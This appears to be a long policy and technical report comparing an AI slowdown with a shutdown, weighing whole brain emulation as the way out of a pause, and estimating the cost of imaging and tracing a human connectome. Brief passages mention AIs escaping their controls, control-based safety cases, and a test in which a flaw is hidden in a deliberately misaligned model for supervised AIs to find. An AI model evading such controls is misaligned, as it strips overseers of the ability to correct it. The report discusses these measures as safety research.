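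A defender of the shutdown replied that the draft sets up an international body with the power to change the rules. Once researchers produced credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use), the body could judge them. The defender argued that anything more specific would be guesswork today, and that better informed people could decide later. Another participant added that if a lack of computing power blocked a government safety team's work, the team could ask the body for more, and independent experts could check whether the team needed it.

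The supporter of the slowdown then asked whether a body that had begun approving AI development would simply be running Plan A. It largely would be, and the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a good enough case for approval. He would accept a case based on control, which allows scaling to begin early, while MIRI's leaders want a lot of human enhancement first.

He was "very sympathetic" to pausing until uploads or enhanced people existed, and would like to do it "in a good world". He also described enhancement as Plan A's fallback if controlled AIs could not do the work. His main reason for not starting there was that he feared the deal would fail first, partly because such deals often broke down in wargames.

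Plan A's rules have a similar gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario gives great detail on how each government would see and, if necessary, destroy the other's chips, but almost none on how the two would decide which uses to permit. Raising the ceiling is one such decision, and the two countries would have to make it repeatedly, with a lot of money at stake. They would face these hard judgments from the first years of the deal, whereas a shutdown would postpone them.

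### What evidence could move each side

The slowdown's supporters have said fairly clearly what would change their plans. If AIs well below expert level kept escaping their controls, they would have to lower the ceiling, and with a low enough ceiling Plan A becomes a shutdown. The supporter in the MIRI discussion said that abandoning Plan A would require believing a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed. He wanted to ask researchers he respected how much each extra year of delay would raise the chance of success. If most of them thought that ten years with AI help would achieve little and thirty would achieve a lot, the case for a longer halt would be much stronger.

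Soares has described evidence that might move world leaders from Plan A to Plan S, but he has not described a result that would move him from Plan S to Plan A. A fair test might use the deliberately misaligned models that Plan A's researchers would build for study. One team could hide a flaw in a model, and supervised AIs given no information about the flaw could try to find and repair it. Repeated success would show that AIs can do safety work correctly when people can check it. Soares could still reply that the same methods might fail on a superintelligence, where nobody would know the answer in advance.

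## The case against waiting for emulation

Some critics of the emulation plan expect emulated people to arrive too late and do too little to be worth waiting for. Others fear that emulated people would be powerful enough to endanger everyone else, and want a pause with no planned successor.

The fullest case that emulation won't help is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong by Damon Binder, who posts online as djbinder. Binder has a doctorate in physics and studies risks from biology and advanced AI at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He is not sceptical of fast technological change in general, and argued in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

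### Why emulation might not matter

Binder expects human emulation to take decades at current levels of funding. He expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even a superintelligent AI would probably need a year or more to emulate someone, because it would have to test its methods on mice and wait for laboratory-grown neurons to mature. By then, people would have made most of the decisions that emulations were supposed to help with.

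Emulations would also be expensive. Binder estimates that an hour of an emulated person's thinking would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as an hour of a living expert's time, and the difference would be even larger compared with AI. He doubts engineering could close the gap. The brain evolved under severe physical constraints, and much of it does things other than abstract thought, so a faithful copy would inherit much of its inefficiency. Developers could train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, but nobody knows whether the imitation would stay faithful over months or years.

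The case for emulation therefore has to rest on something only a human can provide. Binder thinks the best candidates are a particular person's identity and human values. He also considers two other possible reasons to want emulations: their abilities have known limits, and the public would trust them. He finds neither compelling, because engineers could more easily design an AI with predictable limits, and living people with AI tools could provide oversight more cheaply.

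He then rejects the three main uses that people have proposed. The last column below shows how a long pause would affect his objections.

| Proposed use | Binder's main objections | During a long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trusted people and run them quickly | They would arrive late and cost too much, and a slightly wrong copy might not think like the original | Arriving late matters less, but cost and accuracy still matter |
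| Make an emulated person smarter until they become a superintelligence | Everyone else would have to stop improving AI, and the effects of changing the brain would be hard to interpret | The pause stops AI progress, but the effects are still hard to interpret |
| Study an emulation to learn what humans value | Language models, surveys and experiments already provide much of this information | Researchers can still study living people more cheaply |

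On accuracy, Binder points out that drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how someone thinks. An emulation with similar errors might be "effectively drunk or insane". Making someone much smarter would be a far larger change than any of these.

This is a serious problem for the plan Yudkowsky and Soares favour, which needs people more capable than anyone alive. A faithful emulation of a living researcher would be no more intelligent than the original, however fast it ran. To get better judgment, its operators would probably also have to alter it, which is the step Binder trusts least.

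His argument is weaker against emulation after a halt than against emulation during an AI race. He concedes that the case for funding emulation is strongest in a world that has recognised the danger and keeps a global moratorium in place while the technology matures. He also sets aside the longer-term future, including a "long reflection" in which humanity takes its time deciding what to do next. A pause lasting decades would have a lot in common with such a period.

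### What early funding would achieve

Binder also estimates the value of funding emulation now, before human-level AI exists. He measures it by the reduction in existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. His calculation for a $100 million investment multiplies four numbers:

- There is a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would offer a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply.
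- If so, there is a 10 percent chance that world politics would permit a moratorium.
- In that world, emulation would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points if it arrived before the moratorium collapsed.
- There is a 0.3 percent chance that the $100 million would make the difference between arriving in time and arriving too late.

The first two give a 1 percent chance that emulation is useful and the world sustains a moratorium. The full calculation is

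0.10 × 0.10 × 10 percentage points × 0.003 = 0.0003 percentage points.

At the same rate, a billion dollars would remove 0.003 percentage points of risk, or 0.3 hundredths of a point.

The 0.3 percent comes from an estimate that the money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. Binder starts by guessing how much time the whole field's early work would save once human-level AI took over. If that happened in five years, he supposes the field would have spent $250 million and saved one month, and he credits the investor with about 30 percent of the saving. If it happened in 20 years, the field would have saved three months, but the investor's share would be only 3 percent. He then uses a simple model of a collapsing moratorium to convert the time saved into a probability. The model gives at most 0.9 percent, which he reduces because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

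He expects such a small saving because he thinks the hardest part, finding the brain's update rules, will need AI that is already close to human level. Other early work might be useless. A finished mouse connectome, for example, would help only if the researchers had happened to record the right molecules. The field is also too small to spend a billion dollars quickly.

All four inputs are guesses. Binder calls the framework "deliberately very stylized" and the 10-point cut in risk generous, and he made his rough estimates with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI system. If all four were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would change by a factor of 81, to either about 0.004 or 24 hundredths of a point per billion dollars. One earlier forecast gave a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal limits that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Those limits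 need not be worldwide, but using the 50 percent figure would raise Binder's result fivefold.

Someone who takes a pause as given can replace the second 10 percent with 100 percent, which multiplies the result by ten. This assumes that emulations are as likely to be useful with a pause as without one. The next table gives results in hundredths of a percentage point of risk removed per billion dollars.

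| Early investment | Time saved | Binder's estimate | If a pause is certain | If emulations are also certain to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

Binder thinks $10 million might be worth spending, at 1.5, while $1 billion, at 0.05, would be far from worthwhile. If a pause were certain, spending $100 million would look better than his $10 million case does now, but spending $1 billion would still be doubtful.

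The time saved by early spending would also change. Binder assumes that human-level AI does most of the work and finishes an emulation in about 12 months, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI before it reaches that level. Human researchers would then do much more of the work, and less of their early work would become obsolete. If emulation took 30 years and an early $100 million saved one of them, the saving would be 3.3 percent of the total time, compared with 2.5 percent in Binder's calculation. If the expected length of the pause grew in proportion, his model would give about 4 hundredths of a point per billion dollars instead of 3 hundredths. Nobody knows whether $100 million would save a year, but it is several times what the field now spends annually.

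These figures measure the value of speeding emulation up, which is much smaller than the value of having it at all. In a world already in a pause, Binder's numbers give emulation a 10 percent chance of being useful if it arrives before the pause collapses, and a 10-point cut in existential risk if it is useful, for an average reduction of one percentage point. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent and the cut at 50 points would get 25 points. Supporters of Plan A could accept Binder's figure and still prefer to spend the time on AI-assisted safety research, if they expected that to reduce the risk by more than one point.

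### A pause with no planned successor

Campaigners for a pause often give a condition for ending it without naming a technology that should come next. The campaign group PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general AI until people know how to make it provably safe and have it under democratic control. In a 2026 appeal for funds, the group wrote that humanity should not build superintelligence "until or unless" it knows how to keep it safe, which leaves open the possibility that it never will. In *Pause World*, the campaigner Holly Elmore imagines a treaty overseen by a body like the United Nations, where the question would become how much AI people should build.

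None of this rules out emulation. The explicit argument against treating it as the way out of a pause came from the participant in the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy update who wanted to wait for a global consensus. Their reason was that even a kind superintelligent person might destroy humanity by accident. People are fairly safe from one another today, they argued, because differences in power are limited. Someone with far more power than everyone else might misjudge a physics experiment, or sincerely conclude that everyone would be better off in a hive mind.

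Even very rare mistakes add up over the millions of subjective years the participant had in mind. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through one million years without a fatal error, such a person would need to keep the risk below about one in ten million per year, and nobody could confirm in advance that they would be that careful.

Another participant replied that a vastly more intelligent person would also be much better at foreseeing mistakes and at moral reflection. That helps only if their judgment improves at least as fast as their power grows. The second participant added that if even enhanced humans couldn't be trusted, aligning AI must be close to hopeless, and a temporary pause would only delay disaster. The first participant agreed and concluded that the pause should be indefinite.

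The emulations in this argument are very different from the ones Binder describes. He estimates that early emulations would run at most about five times faster than a living person, so a million subjective years would take at least 200,000 calendar years. The danger would come later, from emulations made much faster and more intelligent. Governments could try to allow faithful emulations and forbid enhanced ones, but the plan would then lose the extra intelligence it was meant to provide.

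Under the emulation plan, a small group that most people had no part in choosing would make a decision that everyone would have to live with. This is a reason to seek worldwide consent, in addition to the risk of accidents. An open-ended pause would let the public decide whether to take the risk, including the risk of emulation.

It is much less clear what would count as consent. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, and each was independently 99 percent likely to do so, the chance of unanimity would be only 14 percent. Governments influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but requiring unanimity could easily mean that consent never came. A majority vote would be more practical, though it would expose the minority to a risk they had refused.

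Supporters of a long pause also disagree about what else should stop. One person in the MIRI discussion would wait at least a century, and perhaps forever, for humanity to outgrow war and selfishness. Another wanted people to accept that they are limited, mortal animals and to stop looking to technology for salvation. A third opposed only further work towards human-level AI and hoped for rapid progress in other fields, such as life extension and space settlement.

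One critic of an indefinite moratorium doubted that the third person's hope was realistic. As science advances, dangerous AI is likely to become easier to build. Governments would then have to stop most scientific progress or keep everyone and every computer under constant surveillance, both of which the critic considered catastrophic. A supporter could reply that "indefinite" does not mean permanent, since people could agree to end the pause at any time. But the ban would still have to work until they did, which is harder than holding out for one particular technology. It would probably also have to cover the enhancement of emulated people.

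### The questions that divide the positions

These positions differ partly in their values, such as how much risk a majority may impose on everyone else. They also depend on eight questions of fact:

1. **How much time, money and equipment would it take to image a human brain?** Binder thinks it would be a very large industrial project but a feasible one.
2. **Could researchers discover the update rules, and how soon?** If this needs nearly human-level AI, as Binder expects, a pause that began earlier could delay emulation for a very long time.
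3. **How quickly would a training ban weaken as training became cheaper?** This matters most to people who want the longest pauses.
4. **How long would governments keep a pause in place?** Plan A needs them to cooperate for about ten years. The emulation plan could need 30 or more, and an open-ended pause has no limit.
5. **Could anyone run emulated people under the limits on AI computing?** If not, governments would need to make an exception for the people they were waiting for.
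6. **Could law and inspectors separate emulation research from AI research?** *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress on emulation would speed up AI. Binder estimates that $100 million of early funding would speed it up by only about a day.
7. **Could emulated people end the pause safely?** The emulation plan depends on this, and supporters of an open-ended pause doubt it.
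8. **Would the public accept mind uploading as the goal?**

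## What it takes to image a whole human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, and mapping its connectome requires imaging all of it sharply enough to follow every fibre. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers generally want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, an image of a human brain would contain 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, about 2,400 times as many as an image of a mouse brain.

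Electron microscopes can reach this resolution directly, and light microscopes can come close if technicians first make the tissue swell. X-ray imaging is faster but currently too coarse. A collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged a cubic millimetre of tissue per minute, a rate at which a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But it aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, six times the width of the thinnest axons.

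Storage looks manageable. At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole human brain would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would leave about 19 exabytes.

### Electron microscopy

Before slicing a preserved brain, technicians stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. A diamond knife cuts the tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them on tape or silicon wafers. The microscope scans each slice, and software stitches together the pictures of each slice and lines up the slices to form a three-dimensional image. Each millimetre of the brain's thickness yields about 33,000 slices. Laid side by side, the slices of a human brain would cover 40,000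 square metres, or about six football pitches.

The fastest of these microscopes have 91 beams and can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an average of only 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes. At 200 million, 20 microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. Nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain this way. Multiplying the 80 microscope-years by 2,400 gives about 190,000 for a human brain, so finishing in four years would require 48,000 microscopes.

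An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and three to five years of maintenance costs about as much again. If each microscope cost $1 million to buy and $1 million to maintain, 48,000 would cost about $100 billion. But $1 million is a low price for a 91-beam machine. At $5 million each, plus $5 million for maintenance, the total would be $480 billion.

A 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, supports the higher figure. The charity calculated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years (reported in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). At the same cost per cubic millimetre, imaging a human brain would cost $480 billion to $720 billion.

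Even 80 microscope-years per mouse brain may be too optimistic. The Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain in a five-year project with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. This implies about 500,000 to 600,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

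### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are much cheaper, but they blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a thin piece of preserved brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They then loosen the tissue chemically and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly and pull the tissue's molecules apart. Repeating the process with a second gel enlarges the piece further. At 16-fold expansion in each direction, a synapse 200 nanometres wide grows to about 3 micrometres, large enough to see with an ordinary laboratory microscope. A whole human brain, expanded piece by piece, would become about five cubic metres of gel.

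A fluorescent dye that sticks to proteins in general then reveals the shapes of the cells. Technicians can also add antibodies that attach to particular proteins and glow in other colours. These can show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and where neurons have direct electrical connections, which electron microscopes usually miss. One team labelled more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain by repeating the staining. An emulation would probably need some of this information as well as the wiring.

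The best demonstration so far used LICONN, a method published in 2025. Its developers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. At that speed, one microscope running continuously would cover 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

The standard microscope used for LICONN records about 17 million voxels a second. A newer instrument, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million, or 56 times as many, which would reduce the imaging time from 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. An ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost up to $4 billion and could image a human brain in a year.

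| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | Cost of microscopes for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 | About $100 billion at $1 million each, including maintenance |
| Expansion, LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 900,000 | Not estimated |
| Expansion, LICONN resolution at ExA-SPIM speed | 7 | 16,000 | $3 billion to $4 billion |

The last row assumes a microscope that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its images are coarse. With 16-fold expansion, its present optics would resolve about 60 nanometres across and 190 in depth, roughly three to four times too coarse to match LICONN. Its developers are working on a sharper lens, but the microscope would also have to stay as fast with that lens.

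The $4 billion estimate also leaves out staff, chemicals, buildings and storage, and assumes that the microscopes run continuously. If they ran half the time, a one-year scan would need 32,000 of them, costing $8 billion. Extra protein labels could raise the cost much further. If the microscope had to image each colour separately, imaging the cell shapes and four proteins would take 80,000 microscope-years.

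Some people expect a much lower price. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, who thought a project could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million. Spending $100 million on microscopes at $250,000 each would buy 400 and leave no money for anything else. Each would have to be 40 times as fast as the hypothetical one in the table to image a human brain in a year.

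### Why tracing costs more than imaging

*ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes two kinds of mistake that tracing software makes. A split error breaks one neuron into separate pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. Correcting these mistakes by hand is called proofreading.

Even a very low error rate makes long axons hard to trace correctly. One millimetre of axon, imaged every 20 nanometres, passes through 50,000 images. If the software made random errors at an average rate of one per 50,000 images, it would trace the whole millimetre correctly only 37 percent of the time. To succeed 90 percent of the time, it could average only one error per 475,000 images. For an axon ten centimetres long, the same success rate would require no more than one error in about 47 million images.

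Lost or damaged slices make neurons harder to trace, because the software has to infer their paths across the gaps. According to E11 Bio (2025), a Californian nonprofit that develops brain-mapping tools, no one has yet traced neurons through a cube of sliced tissue measuring a full millimetre on every side. A mouse brain contains about 500 such cubes and a human brain about 1.2 million. E11 Bio also notes that a project tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons needed more than a million manual corrections, or about 670 per neuron.

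In the largest human sample, expert proofreaders spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take

86 billion × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours.

A million people working 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to do the proofreading. At $10 an hour, a typical rate when this work is outsourced, it would cost $3 trillion, about 30 times the $100 billion estimate for imaging.

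The true figure could be higher, because the sample was a slab 170 micrometres thick that contained only part of most neurons, and proofreading just the local axon of a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours. It could also be lower, because 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and fairly simple.

The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain shows the same imbalance. It put the cost of proofreading by people at $7 billion to $21 billion, at least 96 percent of the combined cost of imaging and proofreading, and the length of the whole project at up to 17 years. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, proofreading a human brain would cost $17 trillion to $50 trillion, and faster microscopes would barely change the total.

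### The cost per neuron

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. Mouse neurons are still expensive to map because they are larger and branch more. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron.

To map a human brain for $100 billion, researchers would need to get the full cost down to a little over $1 per neuron. For $1 billion, it would have to be about one cent.

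Between 1986 and 2024, the cost per neuron for small animals halved roughly every five years. If the cost for mammals fell at the same pace, it would take about 50 years to go from $1,000 to $1. Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost per neuron will approach $1 by 2030. To get there from $100 in 2024, the cost would have to halve about every 11 months, which is plausible only if software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

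Schons expects this to happen within years. He estimates that a first mouse connectome would then cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a first human one about $100 billion. Later human brains would cost tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already exist. The emulation plan would probably need more than one person, and imaging and tracing ten brains might cost several hundred billion dollars.

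### Tracing software and mouse projects

The largest reported improvement in tracing comes from PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It generates many possible ways of joining neuron fragments. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, then scores how closely each resulting shape resembles a real neuron. In tests on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour, or about 67,200 cubic micrometres. At that rate, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour.

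At the same rate, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. This is a large improvement, but it is still more than the lower estimates for imaging. These figures also depend on human tissue being as easy to trace as the mouse cortex in the test, and on the images being equally good.

Narrower tools have helped too. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections people had already made to the male fruit fly's connectome. Their method could achieve 90 percent of the value of one stage of proofreading at 80 percent lower cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person about four years, but this raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points.

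In June 2026, Brown, Farkas and colleagues released a much larger training set in *ConnectomeBench2*, with 716,485 expert decisions and more than 4.5 million images from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. They used it to train one vision model for both split and merge errors. Earlier tools often learned from one species or dataset, so shared training data could be especially useful for human tissue, where few neurons have been reliably traced.

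E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes into a living animal's neurons, which then produce different combinations of 18 marker proteins. After expanding the tissue, technicians stain the markers, and software uses each neuron's combination as a barcode to recognise the same neuron on both sides of a gap. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour. E11 Bio (2024) expects the method to cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold.

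Barcoding would be hard to use on people. One of the better viruses for barcoding reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells when injected into the blood. The neurons also have to make the proteins themselves, so the person would need the treatment while alive. Barcoding could not be used on brains that are already preserved.

Work on the mouse is still at an early stage. Januszewski and Jain described theirs as ongoing when they announced the fruit fly map in September 2026. The main American programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Changes in government funding in early 2025 appear to have affected its $33 million project to map ten cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but technical work on it seems to be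 continuing.

### What a pause would leave available

How long tracing takes during a pause depends on which software researchers can use and whether they can keep improving it. The table gives the proofreading time for one human brain, based on the PATHFINDER figures. It assumes 100,000 proofreaders, each working 2,000 hours a year.

| Software available during the pause | Hours of human work | Time for 100,000 people |
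|---|---|---|
| Only tools from before PATHFINDER | 1.5 trillion | 7,500 years |
| PATHFINDER, with no further improvement | 18 billion | 90 years |
| Tools 100 times better than PATHFINDER | 180 million | 11 months |

The first row is about five times the earlier figure of 300 billion hours because it is based on tissue volume rather than the number of neurons. This difference in method affects the estimate less than the software does, since each row is roughly one-hundredth of the row above.

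If governments banned the existing tracing tools along with frontier AI, nobody could map a human brain within any realistic pause. If they allowed the tools but not further training, the work would still take most of a century. A workforce ten times larger could finish in nine years, but with labor at $10 an hour, each brain would cost about $180 billion. Imaging and tracing become practical on a smaller scale only if researchers can keep training the software, which could learn from each correction that proofreaders make.

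Keeping the general-purpose models of 2026 in use would probably also help. They could write and test much of the software that aligns images and manages the data. *ConnectomeBench* tests whether general language models can do the proofreading themselves. But PATHFINDER and the other main tracing tools are narrow systems, so progress in tracing doesn't seem to require more capable general AI.

The tracing would also need a lot of computing. Google used thousands of its AI chips to process the human sample of about one cubic millimetre, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. Even with much more efficient software, a project under the MIRI draft agreement would almost certainly have to run the tracing in monitored data centres. It would also need permission to keep training its tracing models, and getting it would depend on how the law distinguishes those models from the AI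 it forbids.

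## From an image to a working mind: the unknowns and the schedule

A finished connectome would still leave out how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists a third missing value, the delay before a signal crosses a synapse. A connectome also records a single moment, so it can't show how the brain would have changed next. Researchers would have to work out the missing values and the rules for how the brain changes from other experiments.

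### Fast signals and slow learning

For decades, neuroscientists have had good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and simpler versions reproduce the firing of real neurons where this can be checked. An emulation might need more detail. Dividing each neuron into several compartments, instead of treating it as a single point, takes about 100 times as much computation, and the scan would have to capture more about each cell.

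Over tenths of a second to a few seconds, use makes a synapse briefly stronger or weaker. Standard equations describe this too.

Lasting memory depends on slower changes. Over minutes to hours, some patterns of activity strengthen or weaken synapses for the long term. Existing models of long-term strengthening match what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in fixed patterns, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a normal day. Over days to weeks, the brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, and researchers know least about this rewiring.

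Ideally, researchers would watch individual synapses throughout a living brain for several days. But the imaging methods that can show every synapse destroy the tissue, so each brain can be imaged only once. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, though under artificial conditions. The slow changes also depend on gene activity, protein production, hormones and sleep, which most of today's models leave out.

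Small errors in the update rules could matter a lot. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, though people can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore seem like the original person at first and then become less like them over weeks or months.

A frozen emulation avoids this drift because it has no update rules, but it would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Its operators could keep restarting it from the same state and give it notes from its previous runs. If each run lasted ten minutes and reading the notes took five, it would lose half its working time. It also could never get better at anything, so an emulated mathematician who needed two years to master a new field would start every run as a beginner. A frozen emulation could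 therefore answer short questions but not do original research.

### What the worm models show

Sceptics of emulation often point to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the connectome of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, yet by 2025 no model had reproduced its full range of behaviour, which includes learning to associate smells with food.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that crawls, but the body sent no signals back to the nervous system. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team released in 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical source much as a real worm does, but it cannot learn. The team checked five of the model's neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. The network's overall activity also resembled recordings from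 live worms, but the team had adjusted the synapses to make it do so, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The main obstacle is a lack of data. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, partly because the animal bends and twists too much for software to track them. The wiring also varies, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

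Even a perfect wiring diagram would miss some of the signals between neurons. One team stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effects between 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the connectome suggested, because the neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to predict a worm's brain activity without a connectome. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could forecast activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the forecasts kept improving with more data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

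The worm's history shows that a connectome alone is far from enough to emulate even one of the simplest nervous systems, but because of these gaps, it doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

### What the fly models show

The best evidence that wiring matters comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated more than 127,000 neurons, taking the connections and their strengths from the connectome. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and tuned a single number, which scaled all the connections together, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that helps the fly feed.

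The team tested the model's predictions about feeding and grooming by silencing or activating the same neurons in real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the model's neurons did not fire unless stimulated, and the tests covered only a few simple behaviours.

These results may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that the brain's wiring varies little from fly to fly and drives most of what a fly does, whereas learning shapes much of how the mammalian cortex works. An emulated person would be useful mainly for what the original had learned and could still learn.

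Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, whose walking fly used his model. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the simulated brain controlled the body through a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. The simulated fly's few neurons acted like a car's steering wheel and pedals, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body, and they described the fly's vision as "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

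Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a simulated fly body can walk without a model of a fly's brain. Her team connected it to a simulated worm brain and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach the combination to walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that a random network might do the same with Eon's method. Shiu partly agreed, and said the fly was not a "full blown copy". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* adds the objection that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

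Biologists had already mapped the fly's equivalent, the nerve cord, and Eon Systems says adding it to the model would be a useful next step. A map of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map shows local circuits throughout the body working together to coordinate behaviour. The male fly connectome followed in September, and hobbyists soon posted videos of its simulated brain playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check relied on extra training rather than the fly's own circuits. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one song and made little use of what it saw.

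Mason McGill of Janelia presented a more careful test, using a new model, at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. The team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper (许, 2026), prompting the model to walk left or right produced activity in its descending neurons like that of live flies making similar turns. Activating those neurons while the model walked forward made it turn.

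This is better evidence than a convincing video because it compares what happens inside the model with what happens inside the animal. Repeating the test with scrambled wiring would be a useful next step, to see how much of the match comes from the connectome and how much from machine learning. None of these results shows whether a model can learn over days as a fly does.

### How to test an emulation

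The field has no agreed standard for success. Carboncopies, an organisation that follows brain emulation, responded to the Eon announcement by calling for clear definitions and success criteria for each kind of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that go beyond predicting brain activity, including tests of behaviour in a body and of responses when researchers disturb particular neurons.

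Researchers could test the memories of mouse emulations by teaching each of several mice a different task, scanning their brains, and checking whether each emulation knew its own mouse's task. They could then test the update rules by teaching the emulations something new and comparing their progress with that of living mice.

Testing a human emulation would be harder because the scan destroys the brain, so researchers could not compare the emulation with the living person. They could ask the emulation about its memories and check the answers against records of the person's life. But the only direct way to find out whether an emulated person stays sane and capable over a year of experience is to let them live through it, which would take a calendar year at normal speed or about ten weeks at five times that speed.

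### Finding the update rules

To learn the rules by which neurons change, researchers need many examples of how and when a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes after receiving a known input. Scans of living people's brains can't provide these examples, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

The most direct method is to grow neurons from stem cells in plates with hundreds of small wells, which takes one to three months for the cells to mature. Technicians would then stimulate the neurons, preserve them after a set time and examine their molecules under a microscope. Each measurement destroys the cell, so tracking a change at ten points in time takes at least ten cells.

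At large scale, each measurement might cost $30 to $100. One microscope could make about 17,000 a year.

| Measurements in one year | Microscopes | Automated cell-growing systems | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
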